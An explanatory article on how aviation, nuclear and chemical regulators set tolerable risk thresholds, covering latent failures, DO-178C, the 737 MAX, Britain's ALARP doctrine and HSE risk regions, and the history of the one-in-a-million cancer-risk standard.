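Backups protect an aircraft only if someone notices when one fails. Suppose one channel in the example above can fail without warning, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. On an average flight, there is then about a 1 in 200 chance that it has already failed. The frequency of losing both channels rises to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the ceiling, although neither channel has become less reliable.

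The FAA calls these latent failures. Its 2022 proposal for the new rule, *System Safety Assessments*, illustrates them with the 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767. The aircraft took off with undetected contamination in a valve controlling a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then combined with the faulty valve to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died.

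Under the 2024 rule, manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and minimize how long any others stay hidden. An exemption covers systems that would meet the probability limits even if the latent failure had already happened. The rule is stricter where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that further protection is impractical, that the probability of catastrophe after a latent failure is remote (no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour), and that the combined probability of the latent failures is no more than 1 in 1,000. A design that only just met both numerical limits would have a catastrophe probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the one-in-a-billion limit, so it has to do better on at least one of them. If the second component fails at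 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent failure can be no more likely than 1 in 10,000.

Regulators took decades to adopt these limits. Starting in the 1990s, several working groups studied latent failures and produced inconsistent criteria, so the FAA set up another group in 2006 to reconcile them. That group reported in 2010, Europe adopted its recommendations in 2020, and the United States followed with its own rule, 33 years after the Lauda Air crash.

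### What the law requires

Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation rules requires catastrophic conditions to be "extremely improbable", which section 25.4 defines as not anticipated to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. The figure of one in a billion appears in the circular, not the regulation. The circular has no force of law, and manufacturers may propose other ways to show that they comply. The 1 in 1,000 limit on latent failures is binding because it is in the regulation.

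The verbal definition can be stricter than the number. If aircraft of a successful type fly 300 million hours in total, a failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.3 times. That is about a 26 per cent chance of it happening at least once, which few people would call "not anticipated". The FAA therefore treats the number as supporting evidence, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In 1982 it described its probability ranges as "goals", but it now says that they are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and applies them only to hazards that engineers can control statistically.

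The FAA adopted the British scheme in 1982 and aligned its guidance with that of the European authorities later in the decade. Since then, most changes have begun in working groups of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which manufacturers and other interested parties advise the agency. Manufacturers had a strong interest in identical American and European rules, because with two standards they would have had to prove the same design twice. Almost every organization that commented on the 2022 proposal asked the FAA to match the European rules more closely, and the agency largely agreed. It then estimated that the rule's remaining cost would be minimal, since manufacturers already had to meet the European version.

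### Software without a failure rate

Software does not wear out. A programming error sits in every copy from the first day and produces the same fault whenever the same circumstances arise, so there is no population of ageing parts from which to measure a failure rate. A second computer running the same program offers no protection, because it will make the same mistake at the same moment. Exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for complex systems, which have too many possible states. In 1982 the FAA acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had found a valid way to calculate the probability of such errors, and in 1988 it added that nobody could tell how many remained after testing. (Whether testing could ever demonstrate a figure like 10⁻⁹ is a question for a later section.)

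The FAA therefore regulates how companies write the software. The current standard is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an American aviation standards body. It assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst failure condition an error could contribute to. Level A, for catastrophic conditions, has 71 objectives, level D has 26, and level E has none. Developers must trace the code to written requirements, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do many of the checks. At level C the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with three conditions, this takes at least four test cases, while testing every combination would take eight.

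Critics object that none of this shows that the program meets the target. The objectives measure the care that went into the work, and nobody has established that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, or how much safer it is than level B. John McDermid, a software engineer at the University of York, complained in 2001 about the lack of evidence linking stricter levels to lower failure rates. In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies argued that following a process was not enough, and that developers should have to make an explicit case that their software has the properties safety depends on. The good record of airliner software is evidence in the defenders' favor, although it does not show which of the 71 objectives are responsible for it. The objection also affects the rest of the calculation, because engineers leave programming errors out of the arithmetic. A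 result of 10⁻⁹ therefore holds only if the software contains no dangerous mistake.

Another limit of DO-178C is that it mainly checks whether a program does what its requirements specify. If the requirements are dangerous, a developer can meet every objective and deliver software that reliably does the wrong thing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both involved new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time for that angle. In both accidents the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS, working as Boeing had specified, repeatedly forced the nose down as the pilots tried to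 raise it.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, according to a September 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. Boeing assumed pilots would recognize the movement and counter it using controls and procedures they already knew. A major condition may occur no more than about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour and is exempt from the ban on single failures, so the rules allowed dependence on one sensor. Had Boeing classed the condition as catastrophic, the permitted probability would have been 10,000 times lower and a single sensor would have been unacceptable however reliable it was.

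Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the other effects of a failed sensor. The crews in the accidents also faced a violently shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and had to work out which problem to tackle first.

FAA guidance relied heavily on assumptions of this kind. The 1982 circular rejected numerical estimates of human error. If an evaluation found that a properly trained crew could be expected to intervene, engineers were to treat the failure condition as prevented. The calculation therefore assumed that pilots would either always succeed or never succeed. But if a failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and crews mishandle it once in 100 times, catastrophes occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the ceiling.

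Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each high reading, and leave the pilots enough control to overpower it. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which, among other things, required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilot. In response to Section 115 of the Act, the FAA stressed in its 2024 circular that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them. It also said they should examine what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error, and manufacturers may still assume that pilots will respond successfully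 if the warnings are recognizable and the workload is not excessive.

Congress also required modern crew-alerting systems on airliners certified after December 2022, then exempted the last versions of the MAX on condition that the whole MAX fleet received other improvements. These include a further check on the angle readings and a way to silence false warnings. The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026, which brought the new requirements into effect across the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

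In 2019 the FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency announced in July 2026 that Boeing could again do this itself for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Such inspections can catch a badly built aircraft, but not an error in the approved design, such as the one in the original MCAS. Finding a design error like that means rechecking the assumptions in the safety assessment. Vincent noted in 2021 that the industry had no systematic process for doing this over an aircraft's life, and proposed continually checking the assumptions against data from aircraft in service.

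## How does the British system decide that a risk is tolerable?

British regulators combine a legal duty with a set of numbers. The duty, which is older than the numbers, requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The risk is then "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The numbers mark a level above which a risk is normally too high to run, and a much lower level at which inspectors generally stop asking for improvements. Because the duty applies at every level of risk, an operator who meets a numeric target may still be breaking the law.

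### A coal mine and the meaning of "reasonably practicable"

The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner had died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to make roadways secure, but excused them if this was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board argued that it could not be expected to prop up every roadway in every mine. The court rejected this defence because some roadways were more likely to collapse than others, and the board had not weighed the danger in this one against the cost of supporting it.

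Under Lord Justice Asquith's test, the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave the risk alone only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". A safeguard that costs slightly more than it is worth is therefore still required. Parliament later put "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers nearly every employer, and made defendants prove that they could not reasonably have done more. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British reactors, still quotes Asquith's test in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

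The European Commission argued that British law broke a 1989 directive requiring employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, because a British employer could escape that duty by showing that a precaution cost too much. It took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in case C-127/05 and lost in 2007. The court held that the directive did not make employers liable for accidents regardless of fault, and that the Commission had failed to show how the British wording did not meet the directive's requirements. The court did not endorse the gross disproportion test.

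Other critics complain that the duty is vague. No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE remarked in 1992 that neither regulators nor industry had asked for a figure, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. It also isn't settled whether the disproportion has to be gross. In Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), a Supreme Court case about factory workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that only required employers to do what was reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the report of a panel the British government set up to speed up nuclear projects. ONR defends the open wording, arguing that detailed design rules would take some of the responsibility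 for safety away from the operator.

### Three regions of risk

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power, because the public's opinion ought to count and people did not have enough information to understand the basis of regulation. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised after public comment and a second inquiry.

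HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate it when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible. This gives three regions:

- **Unacceptable:** the operator cannot justify the risk in any ordinary circumstances.
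- **Tolerable if ALARP:** the operator may run the risk after taking every reasonably practicable precaution. The higher the risk, the more the operator must spend for the same reduction.
- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is so small that the regulator need not press for improvements, provided the operator keeps it there.

HSE defined the boundaries by a person's yearly risk of death. To set the limit for workers, it looked at the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Some groups of coalface workers, roofers and offshore oil workers faced a yearly risk of around 1 in 1,000, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group should bear for much of a working life, although it admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate.

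HSE set the limit for the public at a tenth of the workers' limit, or 1 in 10,000 a year from any single large industrial plant. A stricter limit is reasonable because workers know about the risk and have some choice, whereas neighbours have no choice and include unusually vulnerable people. However, these reasons do not explain why the limit should be ten times stricter rather than five or fifty. HSE noted that 1 in 10,000 was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

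The lower boundary, 1 in a million a year, was roughly the risk of electrocution at home. About 40 people a year died that way in a population of some 57 million, or 0.7 in a million. HSE reasoned that a risk of this size does not worry people or change their behaviour, as long as they get some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. (The American one-in-a-million standard covers a whole lifetime, so it is much stricter.)

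All three boundaries, like Starr's, depend on what people already put up with, so Fischhoff's objection applies to them too. Roofers may have taken a job with a 1 in 1,000 risk because they could not get a better one. HSE partly met this objection by treating its upper boundaries as the worst that anyone should tolerate and requiring operators to do better. The comparisons are also out of date. About 1,600 people a year now die on Britain's roads, roughly 1 in 40,000, and farming, one of the most dangerous sectors, kills fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its workers a year. If HSE repeated its reasoning with today's figures, it would probably set lower limits.

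### The dispute over Hinkley Point

Michael Barnes, who chaired the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public. HSE replied that Barnes had in effect said what would make that one station acceptable, not what the country should tolerate from every industrial plant. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the general maximum and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

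HSE said it chose the benchmark because a new station could broadly achieve it and assessors could measure it. As with the American core-melt figure, the number depended partly on what engineers could demonstrate. The compromise also meant that people living near a new reactor could expect ten times more protection than the general limit gave to neighbours of a chemical works, although a death from either would be equally bad.

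Barnes also proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant. HSE rejected it as a standard because a company could lower the average without making anyone safer. For example, if 200 workers each face a risk of 1 in 2,000, the company can bring the average down to 1 in 5,000 by including 300 office staff who face almost none.

In 2001 HSE extended the three regions to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which kept the same boundaries for individual risk and added a criterion for accidents that kill 50 people. The regions are still policy rather than law. ONR points out that, apart from the limits on radiation doses, no law requires a risk to be "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable", while the duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies in all three regions.

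### Working out whether a safeguard is worth its cost

In the middle region, the operator may have to compare costs and benefits explicitly. The benefit depends on the value of preventing a fatality, the British name for the value of a statistical life. The Department for Transport set this value at £500,000 in 1987 for road schemes. HSE reported that the department chose the very bottom of the range suggested by studies because it did not want to depart too far from earlier values. The figure was £660,000 by 1992 and is now somewhat over £2 million.

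Suppose a plant will run for 60 years, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of one type of accident that would kill 100 people. An extra cooling system would reduce that chance to 1 in a million.

- Deaths averted each year: 100 × (10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁶) = 0.0009.
- Deaths averted over 60 years: 0.054.
- Value of those deaths at £2 million each: £108,000.

The operator then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor to find the most it would have to spend. ONR has no formula for this factor, but starts from evidence given to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested 10 for high risks and about 2 for low risks to the public. A factor of 2 gives a spending limit of £216,000, and a factor of 10 gives £1.08 million. If the cooling system costs £500,000, or 4.6 times the benefit, the operator must install it where people already face a high risk but may refuse where they face a low one.

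Other choices affect the result as much as the factor does. In 2001 HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer, the usual cause of death from a radiation release, and this would reduce the ratio of cost to benefit from 4.6 to 2.3. If the analyst instead discounts future benefits by 3 per cent a year, as economists commonly do, the 60 years of protection are worth about £50,000 today and the ratio rises to 10. A full assessment would also count the evacuation and land contamination avoided, which could greatly increase the benefit.

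Economists object that the disproportion factor has no principled basis. The £2 million is already an estimate of what people would pay for safety, so a factor of 10 means spending up to £20 million to prevent one death when the same money might prevent ten elsewhere. Defenders can cite research, which HSE reviewed in 1992, suggesting that people will pay more for the same reduction in risk when the risk is high, imposed on them or especially dreaded. They can add that accident frequencies are uncertain and that the law deliberately favours safety. But these are reasons to use a higher value for each death or a more pessimistic frequency, and they don't justify 10 in particular. An analyst who makes both adjustments and then multiplies by 10 has counted the same concerns more than once.

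Another weakness is that the operator makes the calculation and has an interest in the result. HSE acknowledged that regulators partly depend on industry for cost estimates, which "may well be exaggerated". Regulators can hire independent advisers, but even an honest estimate is difficult when a pump serves both production and safety, or when the alternative design has never been built. The burden of proof helps, because an operator that cannot support its figures has not shown that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

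### Arguing backwards from the answer

An operator who has already decided to do nothing can often find assumptions that justify it, such as a short remaining life for the plant. If the plant in the example will close in five years, the cooling system averts only 0.0045 deaths, a benefit worth £9,000, and costs 56 times that. Five years later, the operator could extend the plant's life by another five years and repeat the calculation. After twelve such periods, the plant would have run for 60 years without a safeguard that might have been compulsory at the start. ONR therefore accepts an argument based largely on remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, and normally rejects it altogether when the risk is in the unacceptable region.

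Pessimistic assumptions can lead to the same result. If analysts assume that the containment will fail in every severe accident, equipment to protect the containment will appear to save nobody. ONR warns about this effect and recommends realistic estimates in such cases. Operators sometimes argue for removing an existing safeguard because the saving would outweigh the extra risk. Engineers call this argument reverse ALARP, and HSE generally does not accept it.

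ONR also does not accept affordability alone as a reason for not reducing a risk. It lets operators spread improvements over time, because attempting too many at once can be dangerous, but they must justify the timetable as well as the choice of measures.

### Why good practice usually replaces the calculation

Most decisions don't require this kind of arithmetic. ONR expects operators to begin with "relevant good practice", the standards that it recognizes as satisfying the law in a given situation. These include approved codes, international nuclear standards and methods that have worked at similar plants. Whoever wrote the standard has usually already weighed costs against benefits, so an operator who follows it in full for a familiar, low-consequence hazard rarely has to do so again. Where the possible harm is large or the standards do not quite fit, the operator must also compare costs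 and benefits directly.

Good practice also rules out some of the backward arguments, because an operator cannot start from the existing plant and ask whether each improvement is worth its cost. ONR compares an existing plant with the standards for a new one, and the operator must close any gap unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. An old reactor may therefore lawfully run at a higher risk than a new one, since rebuilding it would cost far more than designing it differently at the start.

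The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complains that the standards only rise. A company adds a feature to its latest plant, inspectors come to regard it as good practice, and the next company has to match it even though the risk has not changed. When Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for British approval, some inspectors objected to the height at which cranes would lift spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

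The company also added filters to the ventilation system, which reduced radiation exposure by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) a year, the filters lowered a person's yearly risk of death by about 5 in a billion. The Taskforce blames operators as well as inspectors for such decisions. Companies often find it cheaper to add equipment than to argue, and many lack strong financial incentives to keep costs down. The opposite worry, that operators will exaggerate costs to avoid spending, can also be justified, depending on who pays.

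The Taskforce's job was to find obstacles to building reactors, and a few striking cases do not show how common the problem is. Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new station beside Sizewell B, told the Taskforce in *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that nuclear regulation is generally proportionate.

### The nuclear regulator's levels and objectives

ONR turns the three regions into nine numerical targets. Most have two values, a Basic Safety Level at the top of the tolerable region and a Basic Safety Objective at the bottom. The table gives the targets for individuals, with doses converted into yearly risks of death at 5 in 100,000 per millisievert (mSv).

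| Target | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation workers, normal operation | 20 mSv a year (1 in 1,000); legal limit | 1 mSv (1 in 20,000) |
| Other workers on site, normal operation | 2 mSv a year (1 in 10,000) | 0.1 mSv (1 in 200,000) |
| Public, normal operation | 1 mSv a year (1 in 20,000); legal limit | 0.02 mSv (1 in a million) |
| Anyone on site, all accidents | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
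| Anyone off site, all accidents | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

ONR expects a new plant to at least meet the levels, and thinks good practice should bring its risk down to the objectives. If an existing plant exceeds a level that is not a legal limit, ONR considers shutting it down. It allows the plant to keep operating only if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk. ONR has little choice with some plants, such as a store full of radioactive waste, which cannot be switched off.

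Once an operator meets an objective, inspectors check that its claims are sound but generally do not ask for more. The operator's legal duty still applies, so the objective mainly determines how ONR uses its inspectors' time. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reports that in practice both sides treat the objectives as targets to reach. Some of the objectives do not follow from the three regions. The objective for radiation workers is fifty times higher than 1 in a million. The regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because radiation was found to be more dangerous.

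The Taskforce considers the public objective of 0.02 mSv far too strict, since people in Britain receive about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. At the same conversion rate, that ordinary dose carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400, which would be unacceptable if it came from a factory. This may be because the conversion exaggerates the danger of small doses, as some critics believe, or because people reasonably demand more protection from risks that a company imposes on them than from natural sources or their own medical care. The comparison with ordinary doses is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

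### Plans to drop gross disproportion

The Taskforce wants ministers, not regulators, to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, because the definition depends on how much society values nuclear power. It also recommends that ONR treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there are compelling reasons not to, and that the law replace the test of whether a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate with a requirement that precautions be proportionate. An operator must now install the £500,000 cooling system where the risk is high, but might not have to after these changes.

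The government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026 (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). The government's clarification of how to define risk was due in June, but by the end of September it was more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). Meanwhile, ONR has been revising the principles that contain its nine targets, and planned to publish the new version in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future*, 2026).

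## Where does the one-in-a-million threshold come from?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted one in a million in 1977 as a limit on the cancer risk from traces of animal drugs in meat. It chose the number from a range of round figures, and it replaced a stricter one that two scientists had assumed in 1961 so that they could do a calculation. The British figure of one in a million a year arose separately, from the risk of electrocution at home.

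### Mantel and Bryan's "virtual safety"

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, officials found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in American cranberries. The health secretary advised people not to buy them, which nearly ruined the industry. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), a toxicologist's history of the one-in-a-million threshold, reports that the secretary's department then asked the National Cancer Institute how to tell which doses of such substances were safe.

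Mantel and Bryan (1961) explained in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that no experiment can prove a dose harmless. If none of 100 mice develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5 per cent, because at that level there is a 1 per cent chance of seeing no tumours (0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). Showing directly, with the same confidence, that a risk is below one in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. Researchers therefore have to choose a risk to treat as safe and estimate the matching dose indirectly. As an example, Mantel and Bryan assumed that one in 100 million amounted to "virtual safety", and added that other arbitrary definitions would also do. Asked later how he had chosen the number, Mantel replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

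To find the dose, they placed each risk on a bell curve and measured its distance from the middle in standard deviations. They assumed that every tenfold cut in dose moves the risk at least one standard deviation further out:

- A risk of 4.5 per cent lies 1.695 standard deviations from the middle.
- A risk of one in 100 million lies 5.612 from the middle, a difference of 3.917.
- The safe dose is therefore the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

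A company that tested 1,000 mice and found no tumours would divide by only 1,000, so the method rewarded larger experiments.

With this method, a hundredfold increase in the permitted risk, to one in a million, raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold, because the difference shrinks to 3.058 and the divisor to about 1,140. The assumption about how risk falls with dose can matter more than the choice of risk level. Agencies later generally assumed that risk falls in direct proportion to dose. On that assumption, getting from 4.5 per cent to one in a million means dividing the dose by 45,000, which gives a stricter limit than Mantel and Bryan's own even though the permitted risk is higher.

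### The FDA's choice

The FDA needed a number because of a conflict in the law. Merrill explains in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that the 1958 clause bars the agency from approving any food additive that causes cancer, however small the risk or large the benefit. In 1962 Congress made an exception for animal drugs that left no detectable residue in food. One such drug was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle. But whether inspectors found a residue depended on the sensitivity of their tests, which chemists kept improving.

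The FDA's proposal in the Federal Register (1973) would have required a test sensitive enough to detect the dose that Mantel and Bryan's method identified as safe. The agency gave one in 100 million as an example of the permitted risk and called the resulting level "arbitrary but conservative". The final rule of 1977 raised the permitted risk to one in a million. In the memoir *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks (2019), an FDA scientist at the time, credits the change to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer until 1975.

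The FDA explained the change in a 1979 notice, quoted at length in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* (2026), a set of research notes. It had concluded that one in 100 million was "unduly limiting" and did little for public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The agency found it difficult to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and took the more cautious figure. Its reasons rule out the extremes, but they would support one in 300,000 equally well.

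The FDA has removed part of the rule the one-in-a-million threshold was written for, but kept the threshold. FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) proposed deleting a definition that let a detectable residue legally count as no residue if its risk was low enough, and the FDA later made the change final. The regulations still included a lifetime risk of one in a million, measured in test animals, in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987).

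### Is the standard a myth?

In 1991 Kelly telephoned government agencies, environmental groups and two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ask where the one-in-a-million figure came from. None of the officials who used it knew. One guessed it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed people just liked the phrase. Kelly concluded that the figure was completely arbitrary, that the public had barely debated it, and that the FDA had never meant it to define acceptable risk.

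The original documents support only part of this. Mantel and Bryan called their definition arbitrary, and so did the FDA in 1973. But the FDA gave reasons for moving to one in a million, even if those reasons did not justify that exact number. Kelly writes that the agency received only two comments, whereas the FDA's 1979 notice refers to "many comments" on the level of risk. The notice also discusses how to choose an "acceptable risk level", so later officials who understood one in a million as an acceptable level of risk had some basis for doing so.

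Kelly's account of the EPA's rules for cleaning up hazardous waste is stronger. In 1990 the agency adopted a range of generally acceptable lifetime risks, from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure was a "point of departure" for discussing a site and did not bind the agency to clean up that far. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the rule said that a single strict number would have eliminated too many clean-up methods before anyone could compare them.

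The EPA applied one in a million to air pollution in its September 1989 rule on benzene, a cancer-causing chemical in petrol and industrial emissions, although Kelly claims that regulators did not. Earlier in the decade, the EPA had proposed to regulate benzene sources with lifetime risks of 15 and 83 in 10,000 and to leave alone those at 1.4 in 10,000 or less, as the US Department of Energy (DOE) pointed out. In 1987, a federal court ruled in a case about vinyl chloride that the EPA had to decide what was safe before it considered cost.

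Under the benzene rule, the EPA first presumes that a lifetime risk of up to about one in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person. It then takes cost into account and tries to bring as many people as possible below about one in a million. Congress preserved this approach in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, and the EPA was still using it in 2024 when it tightened limits on ethylene oxide. The Food Quality Protection Act is stricter. Turner (2011) describes it as allowing a cancer risk of no more than one in a million from pesticide residues in food.

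### A lifetime or a year

The American figure covers a lifetime of about 70 years, so it is roughly one in 70 million a year. Britain's "broadly acceptable" line of one in a million a year therefore allows about 70 times as much risk. Over a lifetime, it comes to about one in 14,000, close to the upper end of the EPA's range. The NRC's objective for cancer deaths near reactors, 2 in a million a year, comes to about 1.4 in 10,000 over a lifetime, slightly above the level the EPA presumes acceptable for benzene.

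These conversions are approximate. The British and nuclear figures count deaths, while the chemical figures count cancer cases. The EPA also makes a deliberately high estimate of the risk to the most exposed person, whereas the NRC's objective applies to an average resident.

The FDA itself mixed lifetime and annual risks. In 1977 it defended a lifetime risk of one in a million by noting that an American's chance of dying in a car accident was about one in 4,000 a year. Those figures make the risk from driving look 250 times the FDA's limit. Over 70 years, however, the risk from driving is about one in 57, or some 17,500 times the limit, so the FDA's comparison understated the difference.

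### What agencies did in practice

*Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) compared the estimated risks in 132 federal decisions with what the agencies then did. It found two boundaries, and both depended on how many people were exposed.

| Lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person | Small population | Whole US population |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | about 4 in 1,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
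| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Above the upper boundary, agencies acted whatever the cost. Between the upper and lower boundaries, they regulated a substance if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved, though this finding is based on only 23 chemicals. Agencies could leave even a high individual risk unregulated if few people were exposed. The EPA declined to limit radioactive emissions from elemental phosphorus plants because so few people lived near them, though it admitted that the risk to the most exposed people might otherwise have justified a rule.

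Kelly cites this research as showing that the real standard was about one in 10,000, but that was the lower boundary only for small populations. It makes sense for the boundary to depend on population size if regulators care about the number of cases. A lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000 means one expected case among 10,000 people, while a risk of one in a million means 230 among 230 million Americans, the population figure that Travis and colleagues used.

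The pattern describes one period, mostly the Reagan administration. The upper boundary for small populations is based on 19 decisions about workplaces, where regulators may have tolerated more risk. Before 1980, officials had generally treated a one-in-a-million risk as negligible regardless of how many people were exposed. Travis and colleagues proposed that agencies adopt the newer pattern as explicit guidelines, but agencies still differed in the mid-1990s over which risks were insignificant.

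### The case for ignoring tiny risks

A de minimis risk is one that a regulator considers too small to need regulation. The name comes from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Ignoring trivial hazards leaves inspectors and scientists more time for serious ones. Rulis (1987) wanted the FDA to set a level of exposure below which a company would not have to petition for approval, and used the potencies of 343 known carcinogens to try to find it.

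Such risks are also tiny compared with ordinary dangers. About one American in three develops cancer, so an extra lifetime risk of one in a million is about 0.0003 per cent of the risk a person already faces, which is too small to detect in health statistics.

*De Minimis Risk* (Whipple, 1987) collects papers from a workshop on the subject, where participants discussed a 1979 editorial by Cyril Comar in favour of such a policy. Comar suggested ignoring, for the time being, risks of death below about one in 100,000 a year unless they were easy to avoid or brought no benefit. His cut-off is about 700 times higher than the FDA's, but both rest on the same general argument.

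### Adding risks up and dividing them

A risk that is negligible for each person may still kill many people. If one chemical gave each of today's roughly 340 million Americans a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, it would cause about 340 cases. A person exposed to 1,000 such chemicals would have an added risk of about one in 1,000. The small size of each risk compared with the ordinary risk of cancer doesn't make preventing those cases less valuable, particularly if prevention is cheap.

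In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances as one of several common mistakes in moral arithmetic. He imagined engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each part of a reactor might then have a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With many parts in many reactors, the chance would soon be taken a million times. Parfit accepted that people can usually ignore a tiny chance, but not when it affects very many people or recurs often enough.

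The same reasoning applies to tiny costs. In 2023 Finkel and Johnson asked members of the public which risks and costs they considered negligible and which intolerable. *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024), a favourable commentary, repeats their example of a policy that removes a 1-in-100 risk from 1,000 people and costs 100 million others a dollar each. Finkel and Johnson object that standard cost-benefit analysis would reject this policy, which saves ten lives for 100 million dollars. Few people would miss the dollar, but a hundred such policies would cost everyone 100 dollars, so a regulator cannot disregard small costs indefinitely either.

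A threshold also depends on what counts as one risk. The FDA calculates its limit for each drug from a person's total diet, according to a Justice Department opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site. So a farmer can't meet the limit by spreading one drug's residues across beef, milk and liver. But two drugs that each carry a risk of 0.8 in a million would both pass, although a single drug with their combined risk would fail.

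Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson turned this problem into a general objection in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). Suppose a policy is certain to kill one person out of ten million, chosen at random. Each person's risk is one in ten million, so an official who ignores every risk below one in a million will ignore a certain death. The official could instead apply the threshold to the chance that anyone dies. That avoids the absurd result, but it requires finding and adding up every way someone might die, including the very unlikely ones. People with limited time and information can't do this work, which the threshold was supposed to spare them.

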